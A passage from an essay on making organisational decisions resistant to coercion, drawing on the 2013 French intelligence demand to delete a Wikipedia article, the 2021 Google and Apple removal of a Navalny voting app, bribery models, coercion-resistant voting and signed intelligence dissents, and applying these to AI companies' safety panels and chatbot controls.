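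A gang can't tell which families to take hostage if it doesn't know who will be on duty. Suppose a company has 20 qualified approvers and picks two at random when a request arrives. There are 190 possible pairs, so a coercer who controls two approvers has a one-in-190 chance that the company picks both. The coercer would need to control 15 to have a better than even chance. The draw must be hard to manipulate, and the two approvers should act soon after it, before anyone can identify and reach them.

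IANA, by contrast, publishes its officers' names, countries and sites. According to its *Call for volunteers as Trusted Community Representatives*, choosing recognised leaders should make the whole system easier to trust. Publishing these details suits the root key because officers act only in a guarded room, on camera, and outsiders can check what they signed. The public can't monitor a bank's vault this way, so publishing its staff rota would help robbers without making the bank easier to trust.

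Delays are more useful against a gang than against a government. A gang holding hostages is more likely to be found with every hour, but it may be prepared to wait. The Northern Bank gang held people for more than 24 hours, so a vault that took one more hour to open would probably not have saved the money. A vault that stayed locked until the following week might have, because someone would have noticed that the hostages were missing. A foreign government can wait far longer. For about three years, China kept the American siblings from leaving.

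For this reason, a company worried about foreign governments should use the delay to let more people look at the action. It could announce internally that a model's safety results will become final in three days and invite objections. A frightened approver could then say nothing and hope that someone else objects. Some actions can't wait, such as repairing a security flaw that attackers are already using. In that case, the company could allow a temporary repair immediately and apply the full delay only to making it permanent.

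### Duress signals and the right to stop

A duress signal lets someone ask for help while appearing to obey. An employee might have two codes that both seem to approve an action, one of which also alerts a small security team. The signal must not set off a visible response. The Northern Bank gang threatened to kill hostages held in two other places, and might have done so if an alarm had brought police cars to the bank. The security team should therefore contact police quietly and let the action appear to continue, and a bank should give up the money if keeping it would endanger hostages.

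It is harder to make a blocked action appear to go ahead when the coercer can check the result. A company could display a normal confirmation while secretly holding back a file transfer, but a coercer who ordered a change to a public chatbot would soon see that nothing had changed. A procedure has coercion resistance if the coercer cannot tell whether the person threatened obeyed. The root key ceremony has very little coercion resistance, because anyone can watch an officer insert a card. An officer also could not signal distress by entering a different PIN, because all the cards share one.

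Most duress signals will probably be mistakes. If 50 employees each enter a code on 250 working days a year and one entry in 10,000 is the duress code by accident, the company will get slightly more than one false alarm a year, and real threats are likely to be rarer. The first response should be routine, such as a phone call with an agreed question, so that employees don't fear embarrassment and a watching coercer learns nothing. A recorded signal may also help an employee show later that they acted under threat, which the Northern Bank official had to argue for years.

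A person with the right to stop an action can refuse without persuading the others. In a key ceremony, anyone with a concern can interrupt before the device signs. But if any one person can stop an action permanently, a coercer who wants to block it needs to control only one of them. With seven people at 1% risk each, the chance that at least one is compromised is 6.8%, the same as under the seven-of-seven rule.

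A temporary stop avoids most of this problem. Any one person could pause an action for a day without giving a reason. During that day, a different group of approvers, chosen at random, would review the action and decide whether to continue. A coerced employee could delay the action but not block it indefinitely. The company should also hide who asked for the pause, because a coercer who learned the name could punish that person's family.

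## Officials demand a removal: Wikipedia in 2013, Google and Apple in 2021

A government that wants something taken off the internet can ask the publisher, go to court, or press one person within its reach to remove it. In April 2013 a Wikipedia volunteer deleted an article about a military radio station while at the offices of French intelligence. An editor in Switzerland restored it the next day. In September 2021 Google and Apple withdrew an opposition voting app from their Russian stores after officials threatened local staff. The app stayed out of both stores until the election was over.

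### The DCRI and the radio station article

The Pierre-sur-Haute station, on a hilltop in central France, relays military communications. French Wikipedia had carried an article about it since July 2009. In June 2010 the defence ministry told the DCRI, then France's domestic intelligence service, that the article revealed classified details of how an order to fire nuclear weapons would be sent. The interior ministry gave this account in October 2013 in response to *Question écrite n° 26305*, in which Verdier, a member of parliament, asked it to justify the DCRI's conduct.

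Prosecutors opened an inquiry in 2010. A vice-president of Wikimédia France, an association that promotes Wikipedia but does not run it, told investigators that only the Wikimedia Foundation, the American nonprofit that hosts the site, could remove the article or identify its author. France asked the United States for legal help, but American authorities refused because the period for keeping the relevant data had passed. Prosecutors then closed the case. In January 2013 the defence ministry reported that more classified details had appeared, and prosecutors ordered a second inquiry.

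On 4 March the DCRI demanded that the Foundation delete the whole article. When the Foundation asked which sentences were secret, the service would not say, according to a statement quoted in Boing Boing's *French spies demand removal of a Wikipedia entry* (2013). The Foundation pointed out that the article largely matched a public video in which the station's commander gives a reporter a tour, and refused to remove anything without more information.

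The DCRI may have had good reason to say so little, since marking the secret sentences would have told the Foundation which details were accurate and important. But without details, the Foundation could not tell whether the material was really secret or only embarrassing to an official.

The service then turned to Rémi Mathis, the president of Wikimédia France and a volunteer administrator of French Wikipedia who could delete and restore pages. The DCRI summoned him on 4 April, and he deleted the article in its offices. Wikimédia France's *French homeland intelligence threatens a volunteer sysop to delete a Wikipedia Article* (2013) says he understood that he would face custody and prosecution if he refused. He had never edited the article. The association thought the service had chosen him because his public work for Wikipedia made him easy to identify.

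The Local's *French agency censored article* (2013) reports that the interior ministry denied making threats and said it had only informed Mathis of "the risk of legal action". The ministry weakened that denial in its later reply to Verdier, where it said that Mathis risked custody for complicity in compromising a defence secret and then agreed to the deletion. It also said he had refused to delete the article when the DCRI interviewed him in February. If so, the prospect of custody probably changed his mind. Wikimédia France said he had not heard of the article before entering the DCRI's offices, which fits the ministry's account only if it was referring to the February visit.

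Mathis posted a notice telling the other administrators that he had deleted the article after the police summoned him, and that anyone who restored it would be criminally liable. The law he cited allowed up to five years in prison and a €75,000 fine, according to *News and notes* (2013) in The Signpost, a newspaper written by Wikipedia editors. The editor in Switzerland was outside French jurisdiction and restored the page on 5 April.

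The page's readership rose by more than 45,000% the following day, and articles about the station appeared in 26 other language editions. The published accounts record no second attempt to delete the page. In October the interior minister praised Wikipedia and announced a working group on the issue. Associated Press' *Long French dispute with Wikipedia appears to end* (2013) concluded that the dispute was probably over.

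### The Russian voting app

The app belonged to the team of Alexei Navalny, the imprisoned Russian opposition leader. It told users which candidate in their district had the best chance of beating the ruling party, United Russia. Two political scientists cited in Meduza's *‘We know this stuff is complicated, but’* (2021) thought such endorsements could add 5–6% to a candidate's result in major cities.

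A Russian court outlawed Navalny's movement as extremist in June 2021. On 19 August the state media regulator ordered Apple and Google to remove the app because of its links to his banned organisation, but neither company did so for four weeks.

The pressure grew in the week of the vote. On Monday 13 September, bailiffs went to Google's Moscow office. On Thursday the regulator threatened both companies with heavy fines, and their representatives attended a hearing in the upper house of parliament. According to Belsat's *Google and Apple remove 'Navalny' app related to 'Smart Voting'*, Apple's representatives said they were technically unable to remove the app. The senators refused to hear Google's manager because he had no certified power of attorney to speak for the company.

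The same day, the head of a parliamentary committee said that the companies' staff could face criminal charges (Meyer, 2021, *Apple and Google’s removal of opposition voting app in Russia draws ire*). Both companies removed the app from their Russian stores on Friday 17 September, the first of three days of voting. Copies already installed also stopped working (Marrow and Balmforth, 2021, *Kremlin foes accuse Google and Apple of bowing to censorship*).

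Anonymous sources described more direct threats. One told The New York Times that the authorities had named particular Google employees they would prosecute. According to RFE/RL, others told the news agency AFP that Apple's staff had also been threatened with arrest. In March 2022 The Washington Post reported that agents had gone to the home of a top Google executive in Moscow. They gave her 24 hours to remove the app or go to prison, according to a summary in Business Insider's *Putin's agents reportedly threatened a top Google executive in Moscow* (2022). The Post also reported that Google moved her to a hotel under an assumed name, where the agents found her.

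None of these sources gave a name, so readers can't check the details. But several news organisations reported similar threats, and the committee head had made one in public.

Apple told Navalny's team that the app contained content illegal in Russia and that Russian officials had found it enabled election interference. The message, as Meduza quotes it, does not mention threats to staff. Google did not immediately comment. A Kremlin spokesman welcomed the removals as compliance with the law.

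Navalny's team had published its lists online two days before the vote, and some people still reached the app through virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country. But Google told the team to delete lists it had posted in Google Docs, and Telegram's founder said the messaging service would suspend campaign bots, according to Meduza's *Google orders Team Navalny to delete Smart Vote's endorsements from Google Docs* (2021). On Sunday Navalny's allies said that Google had blocked two documents and two YouTube videos, according to an AFP report in The Moscow Times (2021). Several of the backups depended on Google, as the app did, so threatening Google's staff put them all at risk.

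Google restored the app soon after the election. Apple waited until the following spring, according to The Hill's *Apple puts Putin opposition app back on Russia App Store*.

### Who could remove, and who could restore

| | French Wikipedia, 2013 | Google and Apple, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could remove the item | Any administrator, acting alone | Staff who control each app store; Apple's local representatives said they could not |
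| Who could restore it | Any other administrator | Only the company that had removed it |
| Where those people were | In several countries | Apparently outside Russia, but with colleagues there |
| Public record | A deletion log and a notice giving the reason | No notice from the companies at the time; Navalny's team published Apple's message |
| Cost of refusing | Custody and possible prosecution for one volunteer | Threatened prison for local staff, fines and perhaps a block on the companies' services |

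Wikipedia required only one administrator to delete a page and only one to restore it. To keep the article offline, the DCRI would have had to stop every other administrator from restoring it, including those outside France. Mathis could therefore obey without ensuring that the article stayed offline. He could also truthfully tell the officers that he had done what they asked and had no control over an editor in Switzerland.

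Google's executive could not give that answer, because only Google and Apple could restore the app to their stores. If it had reappeared on Saturday, the agents could have returned to her and demanded that her employer remove it again.

The deadline mattered too. Losing an encyclopedia article for a day did readers little harm, but Google's restoration came too late for anyone who wanted advice on how to vote. An organisation that relies on reversing coerced decisions has to reverse them before they do harm.

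### Local staff as leverage over a company

A foreign office gives the host government people to threaten, even if nobody there controls the product. The agents' threat to the executive in Moscow could work even if she didn't know how to remove an app, as long as her employer cared whether she went to prison. The managers who could remove it may have been thousands of miles away and in no danger, but they had to decide what would happen to her. The Northern Bank gang similarly used hostages to coerce the people who held the keys.

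Google had more than 100 employees in Russia, according to The Weekend Leader's *Apple, Google remove 'Navalny' voting app in Russia* (2021). Google could perhaps have flown one executive out of the country, but not all of its staff and their families at a day's notice.

A Russian law signed in July 2021 required foreign internet companies with more than 500,000 daily users in Russia to open a branch, office or subsidiary there from the start of 2022. Companies that refused could face penalties such as an advertising ban or a block on their services. Google and Apple already had people in Moscow, so the leverage used that September did not depend on the law. But the law would make it harder for a company to protect its staff by closing its office, and would force companies with no one in Russia to put someone there.

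Such laws also have ordinary purposes, such as giving courts somewhere to send papers and users someone to complain to. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires many foreign online services to appoint a legal representative in the EU, who can be held liable if the service breaks the rules. The representative's safety depends mainly on whether an independent court would stop officials who made an unlawful threat.

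Having no office does not fully solve the problem either. Wikimédia France was independent of the Foundation and had no authority over articles, but the DCRI could still turn to its president, who had a known name, a French address and the power to delete a page. Repressive governments have gone much further than a summons and sent Wikipedia editors to penal colonies, according to a summary of The New York Times' *Wikipedia Is Battling for the Soul of the Internet* (2026).

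### Did law and money matter more than procedure?

How much each organisation had to lose may matter more than its procedures. Google and Apple faced fines, a possible block and the loss of a large market, and Russian courts had banned the app's content. The Foundation lives mainly on donations and hosts Wikipedia from the United States. As far as the accounts show, it faced no French court order, so it risked little by refusing the DCRI.

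The legal basis for the demand mattered. Wikimédia France's vice-president told The Guardian that the page would have come down at once if the DCRI had produced documents or a legal order showing a threat to national security. He could not promise that on the Foundation's behalf, but Wikimédia France says the Foundation always complies with clearly justified requests. An order from a French judge might therefore have removed the page permanently, which the DCRI could not do by summoning a volunteer.

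The timing of the Russian removals suggests that fear for staff mattered as well as legal and financial pressure. The regulator considered the app illegal by 19 August, but the companies didn't remove it for another four weeks. They did so at about the time that officials reportedly threatened named employees with prison. Officials also threatened heavy fines in the same few days, so we can't tell from the dates how much each threat contributed.

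The app's later restoration is also ambiguous. Google restored it while it still had staff and a business in Russia, perhaps because officials cared much less about the app once the vote was over. Apple restored it after the invasion of Ukraine, when it had already stopped selling its products in Russia. That fits the commercial explanation but doesn't show why Apple acted.

If Google had copied Wikipedia's procedure and let any employee restore an app, the rule would probably have failed, because the agents could have renewed their threat. Mathis's warning might have kept the Wikipedia article offline if only administrators living in France could restore pages, because each of them would have risked prison by restoring it.

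So legal exposure probably explains most of the difference between the two outcomes. Wikipedia's procedure helped because it let people with little exposure restore the page, which meant that neither Mathis nor the Swiss editor had to risk prison in France to undo the deletion.

### Moving the decision out of reach

An organisation can start by sending every government demand to people outside the country making it. The Wikimedia Foundation asked for this in 2013, when it said in a statement quoted by The Signpost that governments with security concerns should contact the Foundation "and only the Foundation". Wikimedia Foundation (2023) described a central intake that assigns reports about content to staff by availability and suitability, with no team member responsible for a particular language edition. The Foundation gave efficiency as its reason, but the arrangement also makes it harder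 for a government to find one employee who decides what French or Russian readers see.

A manager in California may still have parents in Moscow, so the company should let anyone in that position withdraw quietly from the decision about a removal demand, without having to explain why.

Local staff should have no technical power to carry out a removal, and the company should say so publicly before any dispute begins. Apple's representatives told Russian senators that they could not remove the app, and Apple removed it the next day. The representatives may have been telling the truth about their own powers, but the senators had little reason to care because the company complied. Limiting local powers stops an official from forcing an employee to make the change on the spot, but it does much less against an official who uses the employee as a hostage to pressure the company.

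Before it opens an office, a company therefore needs to decide which demands it would refuse and what it would do if the government threatened its staff. It could keep senior managers elsewhere, employ fewer people in the country or stay out. Each option costs money and may leave local users with worse service. If a company keeps 100 employees in a country where courts will not protect them, it should expect to give in to some demands and avoid promising users otherwise.

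An AI company could face the same choice if a government wanted the company's chatbot to stop discussing a massacre or an election. Staff in that country should not be able to edit the system prompt or the filters. They could still help the team abroad understand local law and language, as long as the government could see that they had no say in the result.

### Recording removals in public

In his notice, Mathis told his colleagues what had happened, which law the police had cited and that the Foundation had refused the same demand. The notice also included the authorities' warning, which may have frightened some French administrators, but it gave everyone else enough information to question the deletion within hours. *Administrateur Wikipédia sous pression de la DCRI* (moules, 2013) reproduced the notice on a French software site two days later, along with a reply in which the Foundation's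 lawyer said she saw no legal reason to remove the page.

The app stores gave users much less information. According to Meduza, some Russians reported seeing a false message in Apple's store that the developer had deleted the app. Outsiders had to establish the facts themselves. NetBlocks, a group that monitors internet access, used measurements from different countries in *Russia restricts opposition election voting app from Apple App Store* (2021) to show that the app had disappeared in Russia but remained available elsewhere.

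A better record would name the item, the country affected, the authority that demanded removal and the law it cited. The company could publish an entry automatically whenever an item disappears, as Willison suggested for xAI's system prompts. If a court forbids the company to give the reason, the entry could still show the date and the country. Users can see that an app is missing but may never notice that a chatbot's answer has changed, so such records are especially important for chatbots.

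Governments may also want companies to explain removals. In June 2026 Apple removed Max, a messaging app backed by the Russian state, from its App Store (The Moscow Times, *Apple Removes Kremlin-Backed Messaging App Max From App Store*, 2026). It also removed several apps made by the state-controlled company VK, and the Kremlin demanded to know why (Mendes, *Russia wants to know why Apple removed Russian apps*, 2026).

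Publicity can cause harm when a demand is justified. If the French article had contained a real nuclear secret, publicity about the deletion would have drawn thousands of readers to it. An organisation could hide disputed material for a few days while someone independent, such as a judge or a lawyer with a security clearance, examines the evidence in private. The log would record that the material was under review and give a fixed date for a decision. Without that date, an official could make a temporary removal permanent by never supplying the evidence.

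The log should also leave out the name of anyone under pressure. A role such as "administrator" or "regional staff" is enough for readers, and the organisation can keep the name in a private record for any later investigation.

### Protecting the person under threat

On 30 March, five days before the volunteer deleted the page, the Foundation learned that the DCRI had contacted him. If Wikipedia had suspended his administrator rights in that time, he could have told the officers that he was unable to delete anything. The DCRI might then have summoned someone else, but it would have needed to find another administrator whose identity it knew.

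After the deletion, some of Mathis's colleagues proposed removing his rights for his own safety, and others objected. On 6 April five French administrators, including Mathis and others who worked for or helped run Wikimédia France, voluntarily gave up their rights. The Signpost reports that the debate widened to whether citizens of countries with undemocratic security practices should be barred from some powerful roles. Such a ban would shut out many honest volunteers, as a nationality rule does in a company. A temporary suspension that the threatened person can request, and later reverse, would do less damage.

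Letting many people restore a page is also risky, because some of them may serve a government. In 2021 the Foundation banned seven mainland Chinese users after an investigation into "infiltration of Wikimedia systems", according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Wikipedia bans 7 mainland Chinese power users over infiltration and exploitation* (2021). Some of the positions at risk gave access to personally identifiable information. Someone who can identify an anonymous editor can tell the police whom to summon, so an organisation should give that access to far fewer people than the power to restore a page.

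Staff and volunteers also need permission to carry out a demanded removal if they fear for their safety. An organisation can give this permission in advance, on condition that they report the removal as soon as they safely can. This works when colleagues elsewhere can undo the removal and officials will accept that the person who made it doesn't control those colleagues. If officials are likely to punish the person for the reversal, the organisation should get that person out of the country before undoing the removal.

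Google and Apple had some warning of the Russian dispute, because they knew the election date and the regulator made its first demand 29 days before the vote. A company in that position could use the first week to offer its most exposed managers and their families a temporary posting abroad, before officials consider an exit ban. It could arrange a local lawyer for those who stay and keep paying their salaries if the police detain them. The Wikimedia Foundation has a programme that can help volunteers with legal fees, but volunteers need to know about it before they receive a summons.

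## Secret ballots and signed dissents in groups that issue judgements

Russian officials could check whether Google had obeyed them by looking in its app store. Obedience is harder to check when a group issues a judgement. Intelligence agencies, for example, issue joint estimates of what other countries are doing. AI companies and outside testers issue safety evaluations, which assess whether a model could cause serious harm or help someone else cause it.

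A group that issues judgements can hide each member's choice by voting in secret, but this also hides who gave in to pressure and stops readers from weighing a dissenter's expertise. Economists and cryptographers have worked out much of the theory, though mostly for elections and bribes rather than for small panels under threat.

### Why a threat depends on checking

*Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) presents an economic model of groups that use both bribes and threats. The title is Spanish for "silver or lead?", the choice between a bribe and a bullet that drug cartels gave Colombian judges and officials.

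In the model, an official who does what the group wants receives a bribe, b, but bears a cost, c, such as guilt or the risk of getting caught. An official who refuses suffers a punishment, p. The official therefore gives in if the bribe is at least c − p. Suppose giving in is as bad for the official as losing $100,000, and the punishment is as bad as losing $70,000. A bribe of $30,000 is then enough. Officials end up the equivalent of $70,000 worse off whether they give in or refuse, so Dal Bó and colleagues expect threats to keep able people out of public office.

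The group pays the bribe only if the official gives in, and has to punish the official only if he or she refuses. A threat that works therefore takes few resources. In June 2002 the FARC, a Colombian guerrilla group, demanded that 463 mayors resign. Two months later, 222 of them had resigned and two mayors were dead.

The FARC could easily see who had resigned, and the model likewise assumes that the group knows whether the official complied. To relax this assumption, let r be the chance of punishment after refusing and s the chance after obeying. Refusing adds r − s to the risk, so without a bribe the threatened person has a reason to obey only if (r − s) × p is at least c. If the coercer can check perfectly, r − s is 1. If the coercer learns nothing, r and s are equal, and obeying does not lower the person's risk, however severe the punishment.

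Higher pay is a less reliable defence. *Plata y Plomo* (Pulejo and Querubín, 2023) found that better-paid politicians did more to prevent corruption in public contracts, but that higher pay also exposed them to more criminal violence. Paying evaluators well may make them harder to bribe but leave threats as a determined outsider's main alternative.

### How to buy a committee for three cents

*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) showed that if outsiders can see how each member of a committee votes, a coercer can sometimes control the committee with no more money or threats than it would take to control one person.

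In Dal Bó's example, three neighbours jointly own a green space. A developer wants to buy it at a very low price, and the sale goes ahead if two of the three vote for it. Each neighbour would lose the equivalent of $10,000 from the sale. The developer promises each of them one cent for a yes vote, plus $10,000 if that vote is decisive.

Each neighbour can reason as follows. If the other two vote the same way, my vote changes nothing, so I might as well take the cent. If they split, my yes vote decides the result, but the developer covers my loss. Voting yes is better in every case, so all three do it. Because the result is 3–0, no single vote was decisive, so the developer pays only three cents for the land.

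The trick works because the outsider can reward decisive votes differently from other votes (Dal Bó, 2007). If the neighbours vote in secret and the developer sees only the result, the cheapest reliable offer is to pay two of them slightly more than $10,000 each if the sale goes ahead. Secrecy therefore raises the developer's cost from three cents to about $20,000.

The model covers bribes, but open votes create a similar problem when members are threatened. A committee member who expects colleagues to give in has little reason to resist, because a lone dissenting vote would bring punishment without changing the result. Even a modest threat could then sway a group whose members all privately oppose what the coercer wants.

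Open votes also have an advantage, since members who are seen supporting a bad decision may lose their reputation or their post. Dal Bó compares this personal loss with the harm each member suffers from the decision itself. In the secret-ballot version, the people who elect or employ the members can't tell who was responsible, so they replace the whole committee after a bad decision.

| Each member's loss from the decision | Personal cost of a bad vote | Price of the committee, open vote | Price of the committee, secret vote |
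|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $2,000 | $6,000 | $24,000 |
| $10,000 | $25,000 | $70,000 | $70,000 |

Secrecy makes the committee four times as expensive to buy when the personal cost is small, but does not change the price when that cost is large. In the second case, an open vote has the advantage of letting people remove dishonest members and keep honest ones. Dal Bó therefore favours secrecy unless the members answer to people who are both demanding and well informed.

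Whether a safety panel should vote openly depends largely on who would see the votes. An open vote would add pressure to approve a model if only executives eager to release it would see the result, but it may help if the readers include independent experts who can recognise a bad argument. Dal Bó adds that secrecy does harm if the outsider has a spy on the committee, because the outsider then learns the votes while the honest audience does not.

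### One threatened evaluator out of five

Suppose five evaluators vote in secret on whether an AI model is too dangerous to release. One believes it is and wants to vote yes. A coercer wants a no and threatens to punish this evaluator if yes wins. The other four are each equally likely to vote yes or no.

The other four voters can vote in 16 equally likely ways. If the threatened evaluator defies the coercer, yes wins when at least two of them also vote yes, which happens in 11 of the 16 cases, or 69%. If the evaluator obeys, yes wins only when at least three of them vote yes, which happens in 5 cases, or 31%. Defiance therefore adds about 38 percentage points to the risk of punishment. In an open vote it would add 100 points, because the coercer could punish defiance and spare obedience every time.

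The 38 points are the chance that the other four split evenly, because only then does the fifth vote change the result. By the earlier formula, the coercer would need a punishment about 2.7 times as severe as in an open vote to give the evaluator the same reason to obey. Defiance would add only about 18 points in a panel of 21 people with equally uncertain views, and about 5 in the smaller panel if the four colleagues were each 90% likely to vote yes.

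But an evaluator who obeys the coercer escapes punishment in an open vote, and still faces a 31% risk of it in a secret one. That risk is 95% if the evaluator's colleagues are 90% likely to vote yes. A secret ballot gives a calculating coercer less reason to make the threat, but it does little for someone facing a coercer who lashes out at any unwelcome result. That person still needs a way to report the threat and get protection.

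A secret ballot also does little against someone who can threaten the whole panel, because the coercer doesn't need to know who voted yes. If the coercer will punish all five members whenever yes wins, each member knows that casting the deciding yes vote would hurt everyone.

### What a published count gives away

Secrecy can fail even if nobody sees a ballot. If the panel publishes the number of yes votes, a coercer who initially thought the evaluator was equally likely to obey or defy may be able to use the count to revise that estimate.

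| Published result (yes–no) | Chance of this result if the evaluator defied | Chance if the evaluator obeyed | Coercer's new estimate that the evaluator defied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 6% | 0% | 100% |
| 4–1 | 25% | 6% | 80% |
| 3–2 | 38% | 25% | 60% |
| 2–3 | 25% | 38% | 40% |
| 1–4 | 6% | 25% | 20% |
| 0–5 | 0% | 6% | 0% |

A 5–0 vote for yes proves that the threatened evaluator voted yes, so the secret ballot no longer protects them. If the panel had announced only that yes won, the coercer would have put the probability that the evaluator voted yes at 69%, and the evaluator could still have claimed to have obeyed. A coercer who would punish only proven defiance could act on the 5–0 result but not on the bare announcement.

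A split vote can reveal as much as a unanimous one if the coercer has help. Suppose two members of a five-person panel already work for the coercer and voted no. If the panel publishes a result of 3–2 for yes, the coercer knows that the other three all voted yes. A small panel should therefore announce only which side won, even when the vote is unanimous.

*Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections*, a paper by the computer scientists Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson that was first published in 2005 and has shaped most later work on the subject, describes how a published count can expose a secret vote. If a coercer knows that one voter favours the Democrats and everyone else will vote Republican, a single Democratic vote in the count reveals how that person voted. No voting system that publishes the count can prevent this. Protection depends on the coercer's uncertainty about how the others will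 vote, and there may be very little uncertainty about a five-person panel that has argued for weeks.

Their definition of coercion resistance accounts for this with a game. A coin toss decides whether a threatened voter gives the coercer the real secret code needed to vote and casts no ballot, or gives the coercer a false code and secretly votes as they wish. The coercer then guesses which happened. A system is coercion-resistant if the coercer guesses hardly any better than someone who sees only the final count.

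*On the Necessity of Pre-agreed Secrets for Thwarting Last-minute Coercion* (2026) uses a later definition that allows for degrees of resistance. Under this definition, the coercer's chance of accepting that the voter obeyed can differ by at most δ between a voter who obeys and one who evades. In the example of the five evaluators, the difference is the same 38 points, so δ is about 0.38, compared with 1 for an open vote.

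### The fake credential

A panel that meets in one room can use paper slips and a box. Remote voting is harder to protect, because the coercer may sit beside the voter or demand the voter's password. Earlier designs tried only to stop voters from proving how they had voted, but Juels and colleagues noted that a coercer could still order someone not to vote, make them submit a random choice, or take their code and vote in their place.

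Their solution is to let the voter give the coercer a fake credential, a secret code that seems to work but casts a vote that doesn't count. The system works in five steps:

1. At registration, an official gives each voter a secret code and publishes an encrypted copy of it beside the voter's name.
2. To vote, a person posts an encrypted choice and an encrypted code on a public board, through a channel that hides who sent them.
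3. A voter under threat makes up a false code and hands it over. The board accepts ballots that use it, like any others.
4. When the coercer is not watching, the voter casts a ballot with the real code.
5. The counting authorities shuffle the ballots, compare the hidden codes with the published list without revealing whose they are, and discard ballots with false codes.

The coercer can see how many ballots the authorities discarded, but can't tell whose they were as long as other people also posted false ones. That condition is easy to meet in a national election. In a vote of five people, a single discarded ballot would look suspicious, so the organisers would have to add false ballots themselves.

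The scheme depends on several other assumptions. Registration must be honest and private, because a coercer who is present when the voter receives the real code can take it. The voter needs some time alone before voting closes. Most of the counting authorities must be honest. The coercer must also be unable to tell who has posted a ballot, or they could enforce an order not to vote.

Ballots can't allow free text either. A coercer could tell a voter to write in a particular string of random letters, then look for it in the published results. A safety panel that lets members attach anonymous comments to their votes has the same weakness, because a coercer can dictate an unusual phrase.

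Cortier, Gaudry and Yang (2024), in *Is the JCJ voting system really coercion-resistant?*, describe a weakness that remains even when these assumptions hold. It lies in the step that removes invalid ballots and affects every system with the same general structure. The original method was also slow because the work of counting grew with the square of the number of voters, which matters in a national election but not on a panel of five.

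### How people cope with fake credentials

Merino, Azhir and colleagues (2024), in *E-Vote Your Conscience*, tested whether ordinary people could use fake credentials. They recruited 150 people in a suburban park in Boston, paid each $20 and divided them into five groups of 30. Four groups learned about fake credentials and the fifth did not. Participants watched a short video, obtained paper credentials from a kiosk and cast a mock vote on a phone.

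The kiosk used the order of the steps to show voters that a credential was real without giving them proof they could show to a coercer. For a real credential, the kiosk printed a code before the voter chose an envelope with another code on it. The kiosk could not have predicted which envelope the voter would pick, so a matching final receipt showed that the credential was real. For a fake, the voter scanned the envelope first, and the kiosk could print a receipt to fit. The two finished papers passed the same checks, so only the voter, who had watched the steps and marked the papers with a pen, knew which was real.

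Of the 120 people who learned about fake credentials, 96% understood what they were for, and 53% said they would make one in a real election. In the study, 92 of them made at least one, and nine of those 92 then failed to vote with their real credential. One had thrown it away. The other eight had marked their papers, so it is unclear why they didn't use the real one. Some may have treated the researcher beside them as a coercer and used the fake on purpose.

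An error rate of about 10% might not change the result of a large election, because mistakes on each side would partly cancel out, but it would be alarming on a small panel. If all five members of a panel used fake credentials and made mistakes at that rate, the chance of losing at least one real vote would be about 40%. A member whose vote was lost would never find out, because a system that reported the error would also reveal to a coercer which credential was fake.

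The technique also gives a dishonest organiser a new way to cheat, by issuing only fake credentials and keeping the real ones. Merino and colleagues tested this with 60 of the participants. Only 10% of those given no warning told the researcher that something was wrong with the kiosk, compared with 47% of those whose video had explained the danger. If five panel members each had a 10% chance of noticing, a rigged kiosk would go unnoticed 59% of the time.

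Nobody in the Boston study faced a real threat or had to lie to someone frightening. The study also ended within about half an hour, so it doesn't show whether people would remember months later which credential was real. In *TRIP*, Merino, Colombo and colleagues (2025) report that the registration system can issue a credential in under 20 seconds, so speed is no longer a serious obstacle. An earlier version, *TRIP* (2022), describes a fallback for people under extreme coercion, who can register a standing vote instead of taking a real credential home.

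*Voting Under Pressure* (Nissen, Hilt and colleagues, 2026) asked 26 people in Denmark and Germany about six ways of deceiving a coercer. Twenty of them raised the need to lie convincingly, and 25 worried about what the coercer would know or be able to do. They generally assumed that coercers would know how the system worked and would suspect a trick. The participants were all aged 22 to 30, had been to university and only read descriptions of the methods, so the interviews identify likely difficulties but don't measure how often people would fail.

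Most of those interviewed thought the easiest method was to vote as ordered and change the vote later, as Estonia's online system allows. But 16 pointed out that a coercer could stay until voting closes. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (2026) describes a similar attack on sealed electronic votes, in which the coercer makes someone submit a dictated vote just before the deadline and checks that no later vote follows.

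Paper ballots in a closed room avoid most of these problems, provided that nobody can take evidence out. *Publicly Understandable Electronic Voting* (2026) argues that smartphones and postal voting have made perfect coercion resistance impossible in elections, because voters can easily prove to others how they voted. A panel of five can leave its phones outside, though only 59% of the Boston participants were willing to lock theirs away to register. The panel would also need to search the room for recorders.

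### Signed dissents and the 2002 Iraq estimate

A secret ballot shows readers the result but not who voted which way or why. By contrast, an American intelligence agency that disagrees with a National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' most authoritative joint judgement, has long been able to state its own view under its own name.

In October 2002 the agencies issued an estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. Most of them judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed, writing that the evidence did not add up to a compelling case. The Energy Department accepted the majority's conclusion but thought that aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy, a central piece of the evidence, were probably not meant for enriching uranium. Air Force intelligence disputed a separate claim that Iraq was developing drones mainly to spread biological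 weapons.

The names helped readers judge these dissents. The Energy Department employed the government's leading experts on the centrifuges that enrich uranium, so its doubts about the tubes deserved more weight than a count of agencies would have given them. A paper for the public that same month said that some specialists disagreed about the tubes but did not say who they were, so its readers could not know that the sceptics included the people best qualified to judge.

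After the invasion of 2003, inspectors found no evidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. The State Department's bureau had been right about that, but it had not dissented from the majority's claim that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, which was also wrong. A signed dissent helps readers see which judgements need closer scrutiny, but named agencies can all agree and still be mistaken.

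The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in 2004 that it had found no evidence that officials pressured analysts to change their judgements. Three Democrats on the committee wrote separately that analysts had worked under intense pressure. The estimate is therefore a disputed example of pressure from above, and nobody has shown that it involved a threat. It does show how written dissents preserve a record for investigators. If an agency's dissent appears in one draft and disappears from the next, investigators can ask why the agency changed its mind, whereas a secret vote would leave no record of the change.

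Signed votes and opinions can also expose a compromised insider. Suppose one member of a safety panel votes to release ten models in a row, each time despite strong evidence against release. Colleagues who see that member's votes and reasons may notice the pattern, but a secret ballot would hide it.

But a signed dissent lets a coercer check whether the signer obeyed. American intelligence estimates reduce this danger by attributing a dissent to an agency or its head rather than to the analysts who worked on it, so an analyst with relatives abroad can contribute without being named. An AI company could similarly publish a dissent in the name of its biological-risk team, but if the team had only three people, a coercer could soon work out who wrote it.

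Signed dissent also requires people who can safely disagree. The State Department's bureau was protected because it did not work for the head of the CIA, who was in charge of the estimate. An evaluator whose manager wants to release a model has much less protection.

### Combining secrecy with reasons

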